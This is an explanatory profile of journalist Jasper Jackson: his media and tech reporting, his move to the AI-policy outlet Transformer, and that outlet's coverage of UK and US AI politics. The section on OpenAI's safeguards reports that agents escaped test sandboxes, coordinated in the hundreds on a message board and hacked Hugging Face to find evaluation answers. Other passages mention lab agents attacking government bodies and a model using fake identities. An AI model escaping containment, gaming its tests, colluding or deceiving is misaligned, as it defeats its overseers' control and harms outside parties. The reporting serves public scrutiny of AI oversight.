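# Jasper Jackson's journalism on technology and AI policy

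## Who is Jasper Jackson, and what came before Transformer?

Jasper Jackson is a London journalist and the managing editor of Transformer, an online publication on AI policy and politics. Jackson started in that role in September 2025, when Transformer relaunched with a larger staff, after working as technology editor at the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (the Bureau), a non-profit British newsroom. Earlier jobs included digital editor of the New Statesman, a political weekly, and assistant media editor of the Guardian.

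Jackson first covered the news business, looking at who pays for news, who distributes it and who decides what counts as reliable. Jackson then covered large technology companies at the Bureau and now covers AI at Transformer. The later jobs have mostly been in editing, so a story connected with Jackson may be Jackson's own or a colleague's that Jackson edited or oversaw.

Ahmed (2022) gives the fullest outline of Jackson's career before 2022 in *Bureau of Investigative Journalism appoints Jackson its tech editor*, a notice for a trade site on business journalism. Jackson took a master's degree in investigative journalism at City University of London and worked as a journalist, editor and chief analyst at Briefing Media, a London company. Jackson was also special projects editor at First Draft, an organisation that helped newsrooms deal with misinformation. Ahmed does not date these jobs.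 By January 2022, when the Bureau announced the appointment, Jackson had left the job of digital editor at the New Statesman and was writing a freelance media column there.

### The Guardian and the New Statesman

Jackson was assistant editor of the Guardian's media section by June 2016, when a journalism summer school at the London School of Economics invited Jackson to speak. Spina (2016), a student on the course, wrote up the talk, in which Jackson worried mainly about speed. Some newspapers had lost 16% of their advertising revenue in a single year, and an advert on a web page earned much less than one in print, so sites competed for clicks and some grew careless about facts. Jackson told the students that search engines added to the pressure, because "Google is nicer to you if you're fast."

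Jackson was particularly critical of Facebook. Its posts looked so alike that readers did not always notice who had produced an article, and its Instant Articles format, which promised much faster loading, gave publishers less control over their work. Jackson also worried about live video, because newspaper reporters with no broadcasting experience would be publishing unedited material. Jackson thought advertising was too insecure to pay for journalism in the long run, and that journalists could not treat fact checking as secondary if they wanted to keep the public's trust.

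A good example of Jackson's beat is a Guardian story from 8 February 2017, which reported that volunteer editors of the English Wikipedia had decided against using the Daily Mail, a British tabloid, as a source. Other outlets covered the decision for more than a week, and Jackson wrote a second piece on 12 February. The editors wrote that references to the paper were "generally prohibited, especially when other more reliable sources exist". Much of the press called this a "ban", a word some Wikipedians disliked.

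The story also brought Jackson some criticism over sourcing. In *The Daily Mail does not run Wikipedia*, an article for Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper, TeeVeeed, Milowent and Forsyth (2017) asked Jackson whether it would have been better to focus on the site's administrators than on the Wikimedia Foundation. The Foundation hosts Wikipedia but generally leaves editorial policy to volunteers. Jackson seems to have accepted the point, said that people involved in the decision had confirmed various details, and added that administrators would be easier to quote if they published an email address.

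At the New Statesman, Jackson wrote about the same industry with more opinion. Jackson (2020), in *The arrival of Times Radio is as much about politics as media competition*, discussed a new station, owned by Rupert Murdoch's company, that had just hired the BBC's deputy politics editor, John Pienaar. The internet had made it cheap for newspapers to move into audio, much as broadcasters had earlier moved into text, and Times Radio could do without adverts because it existed partly to sell newspaper subscriptions.

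Jackson thought the politics mattered more. Boris Johnson's government had a new majority, and anonymous sources were promising to scrap the licence fee that funds the BBC. Jackson called the more brutal proposals "likely hot air" and expected a slower process, because the BBC was too popular for a direct attack. He thought each presenter who left and each programme that lost reporters would make the corporation a little easier to cut. The column contains no original reporting, but Jackson applies its method to his later subjects. He treats a company's product launch as a move in a political contest and considers who gains from it.

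### The Bureau's Big Tech team

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism hired Jackson in January 2022 to lead its Big Tech project. In its statement of purpose for the team, the Bureau describes technology companies that rival nation states in power and know far more about the public than the public knows about them. The team was to leave aside what other newsrooms already covered and look for systemic harm to people and the environment, with particular attention to people outside the rich countries that gain most from the industry.

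The Bureau advertised for an editor to run such a team in July 2025, probably to replace Jackson, whose arrival Transformer announced about two months later. The advert, reproduced by Roush (2025) in *Bureau of Investigative Journalism seeks a Big Tech editor*, describes the job. The editor set the direction of a small group of reporters, edited their copy, made sure that stories would stand up legally, and saw that every company accused of something had a proper chance to answer. The editor also managed budgets and partnerships with freelancers and other outlets. An editor's credit at the Bureau therefore indicates a good deal of responsibility for a story, but not that the editor found it.

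#### Facebook and the war in Ethiopia

One of the first investigations of Jackson's time at the Bureau, which Jackson co-wrote, examined Facebook's part in the Ethiopian civil war. The Bureau and the Observer, then the Guardian's Sunday sister paper, published it in February 2022. In *Facebook ‘lets vigilantes in Ethiopia incite ethnic killing’*, Jackson, Kassa and Townsend (2022) alleged that the company was still letting users post hate and misinformation that incited violence, although it knew that such material fed the conflict.

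Their evidence came from an analysis of content on the platform and from relatives of people who had died. Crisis Group, a research organisation that studies armed conflict, later summarised the analysis as finding that harmful content was still visible months after Meta, Facebook's parent company, claimed to have removed it. The relatives, whom the reporters traced, connected the killings with particular Facebook posts. A senior figure in Ethiopian media accused the company of "standing by and watching the country fall apart".

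The first kind of evidence is firmer because anyone can check whether a post is still up. It is much harder to establish, in the middle of a war, whether a post led to a killing, and for that the article relied on what bereaved families believed.

Meta rejected the claims. Mercy Ndegwa, its public policy director for East Africa and the Horn, said the company had been investing in safety in Ethiopia for more than two years. She said it had added staff with local expertise and could catch more inflammatory content in the most widely spoken languages, including Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya. Ndegwa described the company's efforts but did not say how much harmful material it was missing, which the reporters had asked about.

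Others reached similar conclusions. Crisis Group cited the Bureau's finding alongside a November 2021 report in The Continent, a South African outlet. That report drew on documents leaked by the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen and said the company had roughly one moderator for every 64,000 Ethiopians. In October 2023, Amnesty International (2023) concluded that Meta had contributed to serious human rights abuses against Tigrayans during the war of November 2020 to November 2022. It blamed both weak moderation and the algorithms that decide what users see. Amnesty's report supports the same general charge as the Bureau's story, though nothing links the two.

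#### The workers behind the platforms

A second line of reporting covered people who work for technology companies through contractors. The Bureau ran a series on the subject, *Digital Sweatshops*, which it described as being about the exploitation behind today's technology giants. Its stories on this theme ran through most of Jackson's time there. The Bureau's index lists each story's date and a one-line description but omits reporters' and editors' names, so it establishes only that the stories appeared while Jackson led the technology team.

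In October 2022 content moderators, who remove violent or abusive posts, told the Bureau that they had too little psychological support and gruelling performance targets. The following month the Bureau described how low-paid employees in India and Costa Rica kept a system running that monitored warehouse workers, who were also badly paid. A February 2023 story covered remote workers who were paid very little to pose as fictional women on sex-chat services. In November 2023 the Bureau reported on the lasting psychological harm that content moderation had done to workers around the world.

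Some developments followed the moderation stories, though the stories may not have caused them all. In April 2023 the Bureau reported that a large outsourcing company had struck a deal after the Bureau investigated conditions among the company's TikTok moderators. In June a lawsuit cited the Bureau's reporting on the traumatic material that TikTok moderators employed by the contractor Teleperformance in Colombia had to watch. In the 2025 job advert, the Bureau credits its own Big Tech stories with enabling workers to form unions and go to court. The lawsuit is better evidence of influence than the deal, because the citation shows that somebody used the reporting, while the deal's timing proves little about why the company signed it.

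#### Gig work and Moscow's cameras

The investigation closest to Jackson's present subject is the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Paid pennies to train tools of repression*, published on 27 March 2024. It alleged that gig workers around the world had unwittingly helped train the facial recognition software of two Russian companies, NTechLab and Tevian. Both companies supply Moscow's camera network, which constantly scans faces for matches with a watchlist. The European Union had sanctioned them in July 2023 for their part in the detention of protesters.

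Jackson edited this story. Niamh McIntyre, Leonie Kijewski, Hannes Munzinger, Carina Huppertz and Lukas Kotkamp reported it, in a partnership between the Bureau and two other investigative outlets, Follow the Money and Paper Trail Media. Jackson and McIntyre are both credited as reporters on the companion article published a day later, The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *How we found our gig work surveillance scoop* (2024).

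The work went through Toloka, a platform where companies pay people anywhere a few pennies to do small tasks. Yandex, one of Russia's biggest technology companies, owned it through a Dutch arm. Facial recognition software compares a face on camera with a stored set of faces, and training it takes many images that people have gathered and labelled. One Toloka task gathered images by offering $0.50 for five photographs of the worker's own face. It asked for people of African, Latino or Asian heritage, presumably because such software tends to do worse on non-white faces, which existing image collections underrepresent. In other tasks, workers added labels by drawing boxes around the human bodies in a security camera still or noting what the person in a short clip was doing. The software would learn from their answers to recognise the same patterns on its own.

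McIntyre found this by reading workers' posts to each other. They traded tips on Reddit, Facebook and other forums about how to finish tasks quickly, and some posted instructional YouTube videos that showed the tasks on screen. Toloka displayed the name of the client who had commissioned each task. The reporters built a spreadsheet that recorded each task's client and description, where the post had appeared, who had posted it and from what apparent location, and the date, according to the Pulitzer Center, an American non-profit that supports journalism. McIntyre said in *How The Bureau of Investigative Journalism is reporting on the link*, an article and podcast from the trade site Journalism.co.uk about technology companies' ties to governments, that the project took a year and was possible because most of the material was open to anyone, sometimes with the help of a Russian VPN.

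That is strong evidence of who commissioned the work. The Bureau also found workers in India, Turkey, Pakistan and Bangladesh who had done it. One of them, in India, was alarmed to learn what the labels might have been for. There is also good evidence of harm in Moscow. OVD-Info, a Russian human rights organisation, counted at least 19 people whom the police detained after the city's cameras identified them at commemorations of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who had died in prison that February. The link between the workers' labels and these arrests is an inference. The workers trained the companies' software, and the companies supply the city, but nobody can trace a particular box that a worker drew to a particular arrest.

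The reporting is weakest on dates. If Toloka's European companies kept serving the two firms after July 2023, they might have broken EU sanctions. The Bureau's evidence for NTechLab was two screen recordings of one task, posted on YouTube in September 2023, one of which briefly showed news headlines from 4 September. Its evidence for Tevian was only a screenshot that a worker uploaded in December, which the Bureau acknowledged might have been older.

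Toloka replied that both clients' contracts were with its Russian subsidiary, and that none of its Swiss, EU or US entities had ever served them or taken their money. It called the volume of work "immaterial" while it was moving Russian clients to a separate platform. Since that move began only in December 2023, Toloka more or less conceded that some work continued after the sanctions, but disputed which company was responsible. Yandex's Russian arm confirmed that it was still working with NTechLab in March 2024. NTechLab had told Reuters a year earlier that the Moscow metro no longer used its software, but would not comment on the rest of the city's surveillance.

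No enforcement action is known to have followed publication. The sanctions on NTechLab and Tevian came while the reporters were still working on the project, so they were not a result of its publication. *Tips to Investigate AI Labor Abuses in the Global South*, which came out of a panel at the Global Investigative Journalism Network's conference in Malaysia, called the project "stunning" and held it up as a model.

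### The move to Transformer

Transformer started as a weekly newsletter that Shakeel Hashim, a former journalist at the Economist, wrote mostly alone. About a year later, in September 2025, Transformer announced it was becoming a newsroom, with reported features, analysis and outside opinion alongside the newsletter. Jackson joined as managing editor and Celia Ford, formerly of Vox and Wired, as a reporter in the San Francisco Bay Area. Other people wrote the launch articles, on subjects from the smuggling of AI chips to the environmental impact of AI. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit, publishes Transformer, and the money comes mainly from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving.

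Transformer is small and written for a narrow readership of "decision makers" who might affect how AI develops. In a job advert for a head of audience on 9 April 2026, it said it had over 11,000 subscribers, with particular growth in Washington, and aimed to have more than 20,000 by the end of the year. Its newsroom then had four people. By October 2026, its staff page listed six people: Hashim; Jackson; Ford; Veronica Irwin, who covers AI policy in Washington; Jamie Condliffe, who edits the opinion section; and Oliver Kemp, the new head of audience, who had also worked at the Bureau.

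Jackson runs Transformer's daily operation and edits the work of staff and freelance writers. Hashim leads the newsroom and sets its strategy, and Condliffe commissions and edits opinion pieces by outside authors, so Jackson is not chiefly responsible for the publication's overall direction or its guest opinion. Jackson also writes for Transformer, but much less than the reporters do.

Jackson's editing is occasionally visible to the public. On 6 November 2025 he posted on Bluesky that he had enjoyed editing Duncan Weldon's article *History suggests the AI backlash will fail*, which looks at earlier revolts against new technology, from Venetian monks to nineteenth-century textile workers. Four days later he was advertising for a senior policy reporter in or near Washington, the job Irwin now holds.

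## What has Jackson written about AI policy?

Jackson has bylines on only a small part of Transformer's AI coverage. The known pieces are a news item on British ministers (September 2025), three predictions (January 2026), and two pieces from August 2026: an article about rogue OpenAI agents, written with Celia Ford, and an essay on jobs. Transformer's weekly issues may include a few more.

### Telling who wrote what

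The Weekly Briefing, Transformer's weekly news issue, often lists several authors at the top. Those names cover the whole issue, and only a name at the end of a passage shows who wrote that passage. The issue of 24 October 2025, *The AI midterms have already begun*, listed Hashim and Jackson, but Hashim alone signed the lead, about two AI safety advocates running for Congress. The issue of 28 August 2026 listed Jackson, Ford and Irwin, and Jackson alone signed the lead. Most of each issue is short unsigned notes, which any of the listed authors could have written.

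Separate articles usually have an ordinary byline, but Jackson's name rarely appears there either. Of 12 pieces that Transformer published between 18 December 2025 and mid-January 2026, only the joint article of predictions credits Jackson. Several issues from autumn 2026 also don't credit Jackson, such as Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026).

Jackson, Transformer's managing editor in London, oversaw its two most prominent stories about the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models, but Hashim wrote them. The first revealed in October 2025 that AISI had hired Adam Beaumont, formerly AI chief at the intelligence agency GCHQ, as interim director. The second covered AISI's December finding that AI was making dangerous laboratory work accessible to novices.

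### Britain's AI ministers

Jackson wrote an item on British politics for *What Ted Cruz’s SANDBOX Act would actually do*, the issue that marked Transformer's relaunch. It starts with a Financial Times report that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia would announce a British infrastructure deal during Donald Trump's state visit. Nvidia would provide the chips, OpenAI the AI tools and the British government the energy. Jackson expected ministers to trumpet the deal because they hoped AI would raise low productivity and help fill a hole in the public finances.

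Soon after Liz Kendall replaced Peter Kyle as technology secretary, Jackson judged her "slightly less immediately concerned about AI than her predecessor". He based this on a single parliamentary answer. An MP had asked about the failure to pass a law on catastrophic AI harms, and Kendall replied with a general promise that Britain would benefit from AI and that people would be protected. Ministers often give bland answers, so this is weak evidence of what Kendall thought.

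Jackson expected the detailed work to fall to a new junior minister, Kanishka Narayan, a former civil servant and venture capital investor. Jackson wrote that Narayan "by all accounts takes AI capabilities and risks very seriously", and an unnamed insider in Welsh politics called him "sensible".

Transformer's longer profile, *Britain’s new AI minister actually ‘gets’ AI*, further supports that judgement. Its authorship is uncertain, so it does not count here as Jackson's writing, though Jackson would have overseen it. Tommy Shaffer Shane of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, described talking to Narayan about models escaping control and bad actors misusing them, and found him "concerned, open-minded". Narayan had told a summit in late 2024 that people should discuss catastrophic and less extreme risks together rather than choose between them. The profile also raises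 doubt about how much influence a junior minister would have. At the time, the industry expected a consultation on a much-delayed AI bill within weeks.

Jackson was right to point readers towards Narayan, who has since gained influence. His official biography, *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*, dates his promotion to Minister of State for AI to 20 July 2026. He was the first AI minister to attend cabinet, according to The Next Web's *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister*. The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, scrapped Kendall's old department at the same time.

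It is harder to say whether he takes the risks "very seriously". When MPs asked him how Britain's approach to AI should change, he described two existing priorities, small technology companies and British sovereignty, according to a UK Parliament transcript. The question was about the economy, so his answer reveals little about his view of the risks. His statement on his promotion mentioned "real risks", but an academic quoted in the University of Salford's *Andy Burnham appoints UK's first dedicated AI minister* took these to be risks to jobs and from the pace of change. Kendall's questioner had catastrophic harm in mind instead.

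The government still had no AI bill in autumn 2026. In September more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

Later that month, at the Labour Party conference, Narayan said that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. Breese (2026), in *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*, reports his two reasons: Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build it, and copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model because training one means copying huge amounts of other people's work. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

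The copyright argument is weak. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer can train on material it owns or has licensed. If it copies material without permission, it risks a civil claim from the owners, which is different from a prohibition. Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing, another law firm, knew of no leading case on training. The closest was Getty Images' suit against Stability AI, but Getty dropped its training claim after accepting that there was no evidence any training had taken place in Britain.

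The infrastructure argument is only a little better, because the government is trying to end the shortage it is based on. Narayan put Britain's data centre capacity at about 1.4 gigawatts and wanted much more by 2030. His former department had already estimated 1.6 gigawatts in autumn 2024, and forecasts for 2030 range from 3.3 to 6.3 gigawatts. Nobody knows how much superintelligence would need. Both arguments also concern only what companies build in Britain. A system built in California could still do harm in Britain, and in the weeks around the conference news outlets reported that agents from American laboratories had attacked government bodies in Australia and Canada.

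The government has done more about testing than about legislation. On 23 September it made Jade Leung vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to its AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). In October the United States dropped a request that its AI companies withhold new models from AISI, according to Linford (*Britain's AI testers return as calls for oversight widen*, 2026). That was good news for AISI, but the episode also showed that Washington could interrupt the institute's work.

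Jackson's item didn't predict a bill, so the lack of one doesn't refute it. Narayan was interested in AI, and he did rise, but his argument against legislating is careless for a minister whom Jackson's sources thought so well informed.

### Three predictions for 2026

On 2 January 2026, Hashim, Jackson and Ford each made three forecasts in Transformer's *Nine AI predictions for 2026* (2026). Jackson predicted that the AI bubble would deflate or pop, that the damage would spread well beyond technology companies, and that "world models" would attract more attention.

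Jackson called a crash in AI investment "if not guaranteed, then highly likely". OpenAI was reportedly raising money at a valuation of $830 billion, roughly 40 times its annualised revenue of about $20 billion, and was far from profitable. The consultancy Bain estimated that AI companies would need $2 trillion in combined annual revenue by 2030 to pay for the computing power they were expected to want, and would fall $800 billion short. Investors were also paying more to insure against a default by Oracle, a large builder of data centres, than at any time since 2009. Jackson did not think AI itself was a bubble, but argued that even if the technology eventually justified the prices, investors might lose patience first.

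No crash had come by early December 2026. Jackson, Ford and Irwin (2026) wrote in *Think people hate AI now?* that in late August the Dow Jones was at a record and Anthropic was planning a stock market flotation that could raise more than $100 billion. Jackson's forecast has a few weeks left to run and looks wrong. It is also hard to score exactly, because he did not say which prices would have to fall, or how far, to count as deflating. Hashim predicted in the same article that the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic would keep soaring, and a reader pointed out the contradiction in the comments. So far Hashim's prediction has been more accurate.

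The second prediction depended on the first. Technology companies had moved more than $120 billion of data centre spending off their balance sheets through special purpose vehicles, separate companies that Wall Street firms finance. Lenders had also begun to pool AI debt and sell it to outside investors, including pension funds, much as banks had done with mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis. But Jackson noted that the data centres were real assets and that nobody was passing off AI debt as risk-free. The prediction remains untested because there has been no crash, but the mechanism is plausible, and Jackson explained it more precisely than anything else in the three forecasts.

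A world model is an AI system that represents how its surroundings behave and can use this to predict what an action will do. Jackson thought such systems might suit robotics, and perhaps creative work, better than large language models, whose abilities remained uneven. Jackson forecast only that language models would share "at least some of the spotlight", which almost any prominent world model would satisfy. The suggestion that further progress might need a different architecture has held up less well, because language models continued to improve quickly during 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic* that by September Anthropic was saying that AI "leads" more than a quarter of the company's research and development.

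### OpenAI and its safeguards

Jackson has addressed OpenAI's safeguards twice. The first time, in a brief public comment in October 2025, Jackson said OpenAI could have adopted something like SynthID for its AI video. SynthID is Google's watermark for AI-generated material, which software can detect but viewers cannot see. That month, OpenAI promised to crack down on unauthorised deepfakes made with Sora, its video generator, after complaints from the actor Bryan Cranston and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. A watermark would help people identify a fake but would not stop anyone from making one, so it would have met only part of the complaint.

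The second, *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026), was much more substantial. It examined an inquiry into an incident that July. OpenAI agents broke out of their sandboxes, the closed environments in which the company was testing them, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were looking for the answers to the task OpenAI was evaluating them on. About 1,200 agents co-operated through a message board, and about 700 took part in the attack.

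OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before the hack on 11 July. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. Another team found related activity on 27 June, and an outage on the board set off a security incident on 5 July. After the hack, OpenAI took another week to work out what was happening.

Jackson and Ford were more concerned about the inquiry than about the hack. They credited OpenAI with inviting three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. But the researchers had only six days and too much material to read, so they relied heavily on Sol, an OpenAI model that had itself been involved. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation". OpenAI gave them fuller data only near the end and no access to the unreleased model behind 95% of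 the agents. It also limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, although the activity had started weeks earlier.

Jackson and Ford acknowledged that OpenAI might have had good reasons for these limits. But they objected that the company under investigation had chosen the investigators and the evidence, and would decide what to do next. They were less sure how to fix this. They wanted more transparency, but saw pitfalls in government licensing and no agreement on how outside monitoring should work.

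Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) supports the main criticism. It also gives six days for the work and says the researchers concentrated on the week from 7 to 13 July. But Jackson and Ford refer to more than a million message board entries, while Axios gives more than 70,000 messages and files. The counts may measure different things, but METR also gives the smaller one, which is probably more reliable. Jackson and Ford's article relies on the investigators' report and public posts, so it contributes an argument rather than new facts.

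Some of what Jackson and Ford wanted has since begun. In October, the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, assigned an official to set up an incident reporting system. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the task force later gave frontier AI developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The central objection still stands if developers can choose their own auditors.

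A week later, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) linked to the article when mentioning an AISI report in which an Anthropic model took on "multiple fake identities".

### Jobs and public anger

Jackson's lead article in the 28 August issue, published the day after the OpenAI article, was about jobs. He wrote that many Americans hated data centres, although few had suffered much from them. He argued that AI would soon affect jobs, which people cared about far more, and that the reaction would be correspondingly worse.

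Jackson's main evidence was a figure that Anthropic reportedly planned to give investors, which put the potential market for its products at more than $30 trillion, based on all the paid work its models might do. Jackson called such figures "pie-in-the-sky" but thought that even a tiny fraction would matter. One per cent would be $300 billion of work a year, most of which people now do for pay. Jackson also cited Bill Gates, who expected many jobs in customer support, software engineering and paralegal work to disappear for good, and proposed taxing robot labour and reserving some roles for humans. Jackson thought the industry's own ideas, such as a universal basic income, were too vague and distant to help people who lost work soon.

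Jackson acknowledged that AI had not yet caused mass unemployment. His essay contains no employment data, and he bases his claim that models can already replace some workers largely on what "anyone who uses AI models with any regularity can see". That is a weak basis for a labour market forecast, because a model that can do some of a person's tasks may not replace the person. In January, Jackson had overseen a Transformer feature by Lynette Bye on why experts cannot agree about AI's effect on jobs. The political half of his argument is stronger, because people who lose their jobs will have an obvious target to blame if AI companies tell investors that they expect to capture trillions of dollars of paid work.

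## What has Transformer reported on laws, political money and AI companies with Jackson as managing editor?

Shakeel Hashim, Veronica Irwin, Celia Ford and freelance writers produced most of Transformer's reporting on laws, political money and AI companies. Jackson oversaw it as managing editor, but no source credits Jackson with writing or editing any of the stories below. Hashim wrote more of them than anyone else.

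### State laws and preemption

Preemption is federal action that overrides or blocks state laws. The AI industry has wanted it because states have moved faster than Congress. In September 2025, California enacted SB 53, which requires the largest developers of frontier AI to publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents. New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June. One national rule would be simpler for companies, but opponents feared that the federal government would override state laws without replacing them.

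In October 2025, Nicky Woolf, a former Guardian reporter, wrote about the first attempt to ban state AI regulation. *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* described how a ten-year ban passed the House of Representatives inside Donald Trump's main budget bill before many people had noticed it. Some of Trump's usual supporters then opposed it. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, objected that it would undo a child protection law her state had just passed. Seventeen Republican governors wrote to the leaders of Congress. Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and others helped defeat a compromise that would have cut the ban to five years, and the Senate removed the ban from the bill by 99 votes to one.

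That margin exaggerates the opposition. Mark Beall, a lobbyist for AI safeguards, told Woolf that by the early hours everyone had realised "the votes weren't there", so many senators were probably joining the winning side. Woolf's headline also groups together very different motives. Paxton wanted light regulation with protection for children, and the governors were defending the powers of their states. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, objected on religious grounds to building something greater than the human mind. Only some of these concerns are AI safety as researchers use the term, which mostly refers to catastrophic risk.

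Jackson shared the article on Bluesky on 24 October and found it "so fascinating" that "MAGA types" had begun to break with Trump over AI, but gave no opinion on the ban.

Woolf's headline looked more accurate by the following spring. In May 2026, more than 60 of Trump's allies, including Bannon, asked him to test and approve the most powerful models before their release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Amy Kremer, the subject of Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, also signed. Kremer had helped get the permit for the rally before the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, and now chairs Humans First, a group that mobilises conservatives against AI companies.

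#### The draft executive order

After the defeat in the Senate, the White House considered acting without Congress. On 19 November 2025 Hashim published a draft executive order on preemption. The Information, Reuters and Semafor had already reported on the draft, but Transformer was the first to print it in full.

The draft would have set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. It suggested arguing that such laws unconstitutionally regulate trade between states. States whose laws the government considered onerous would have lost some federal broadband money. The draft also would have directed the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, to start work on a national reporting standard that would override conflicting state rules. It described SB 53 as resting on a "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophic risk.

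Hashim pointed out that the trade argument closely resembled one the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had published in September. The resemblance suggests the firm may have supplied the idea but doesn't establish it, because lawyers have long used the same constitutional doctrine against state regulation. A White House official told The Information that any talk of an order before its announcement was "speculation".

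Because the text was public, lawyers could examine it before Trump signed anything. Bullock (2025) reviewed the six-page draft that same month in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, written for LawAI, a legal research group. Congress then rejected preemption a second time, declining to add it to the annual defence bill, as Hashim reported on 3 December. Hashim and Ford reported in the 12 December issue of Transformer that Trump had signed an order.

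An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state law by itself. The government still has to win in court or withhold money to persuade states to back down. States continued to legislate, and Illinois passed a law on AI audits in July 2026.

#### New York's RAISE Act

Alex Bores, a Democratic member of New York's state assembly, introduced the RAISE Act, and industry groups fought it for months. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reported that one of these groups spent at least $300,000 opposing AI regulation in the state in 2025.

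Issie Lapowsky, a freelance journalist, broke the next story on 11 December, nine days before Governor Kathy Hochul's deadline to sign or veto the bill. Lapowsky reported in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that Hochul wanted to replace the bill's whole text with an almost word-for-word copy of SB 53. Two people who had read the governor's edits described them anonymously.

The two texts differed in several ways:

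- RAISE covered developers that had spent more than $100m on computing power for training, while the replacement covered only those with annual revenue above $500m. A company could therefore build a powerful model and escape the main duties until it had large sales.
- RAISE banned the release of a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The replacement required companies to publish their test results but let them release a model that had failed.
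- Under RAISE, companies had to report an incident once they had evidence of an increased risk. Under the replacement, they would report only after harm had occurred.
- RAISE set fines of up to $10m for a first violation and $30m for later ones. Hochul proposed a cap of $1m.
- RAISE also covered companies that use a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities, as the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly did. The replacement left this out.

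SB 53 already bound the same companies in California, so copying it in New York would have changed little, except that New York's attorney general could also punish violations. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) described similar changes and credited Transformer with the news.

Lapowsky's account of Hochul's motives is less well supported. An industry-funded group had just begun running adverts against Bores, and one source guessed, from a "gut reaction", that the adverts had scared the governor. But Bores had also recently held a fundraiser that raised $250,000 for Hochul's campaign. Hochul's spokesperson said that donations had no effect on government decisions.

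The final RAISE Act differs from California's law, which Hochul had wanted to copy. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the Act kept the 72-hour deadline for incident reports and created a state office to monitor AI. Companies must still publish safety plans, but no longer before releasing a model, and the maximum fines fell to $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones. The Paypers, in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), puts the revenue threshold at $500m, as Hochul wanted, and reports that California allows 15 days for incident reports. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

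Lapowsky's story was right about Hochul's opening position, and the final law fell between the two texts, closer to Hochul's. The line "Hochul guts the RAISE Act" in Transformer's 12 December issue was premature, because the two sides were still negotiating.

Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) pointed out that the Trump administration could still use its new order to challenge the Act.

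### Targeted Victory and the industry's super PAC

A super PAC is a US political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. It must name its donors, but some political non-profits do not have to, so campaigners often run one of each.

The AI industry's main super PAC is Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025 with more than $100m from Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It has a Democratic arm (Think Big), a Republican arm (American Mission) and an affiliated non-profit (Build American AI).

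In December 2025 Transformer published *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*, whose authorship is uncertain. The article connected this network with Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm. Zac Moffatt, the firm's co-founder, runs Leading the Future with Josh Vlasto, a spokesman for the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Nathan Leamer, the director of Build American AI, and Jill Barclay, its president, are former Targeted Victory executives. Another former executive of the firm went to Andreessen Horowitz to lobby on AI.

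Hashim traced a tech non-profit's spending in Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy*, published on 29 January 2026. Leamer had often commented on technology policy as head of the Digital First Project, but Hashim found that no such legal entity existed. Leamer said it was "a project within American Resolve", a non-profit that a Targeted Victory vice-president had set up in 2022.

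American Resolve's tax filings show that about 82% of its spending in 2022 and 2023 went to the firm Targeted Victory. The firm received $200,405 of the $266,405 the non-profit spent in 2022, and $344,038 of $399,473 in 2023. American Resolve recorded no payroll spending in 2022. It spent another $157,500 in 2024, but the filing does not break the sum down. A Targeted Victory partner now runs the non-profit, and Barclay is its secretary.

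The filings are good evidence that a non-profit mainly paid the consultancy that created it. They do not show that any of this money reached Leading the Future, which did not exist until 2025. The two are connected through people, and political consultants often work for several clients in the same field.

Leamer did not dispute the figures. He declined to list the donors to his organisations and said Transformer's funders were on "an ideological crusade to stop American leadership in AI". His response doesn't explain American Resolve's spending, though Transformer's funders are a fair subject for scrutiny. Targeted Victory and the two men who had run the non-profit did not respond.

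Transformer has also raised questions about the other side's funding. In April 2026, Irwin asked why Public First Action, an Anthropic-backed group that supports AI safety candidates, was not disclosing all its donors.

### The midterm campaigns

In the 24 October 2025 issue of Transformer, Hashim wrote that two candidates for the House of Representatives would find out whether campaigning for AI safety brought grassroots support or got them "crushed by tech company money". They were Bores, in Manhattan, and Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind SB 53. Bores raised $1.2m on his first day.

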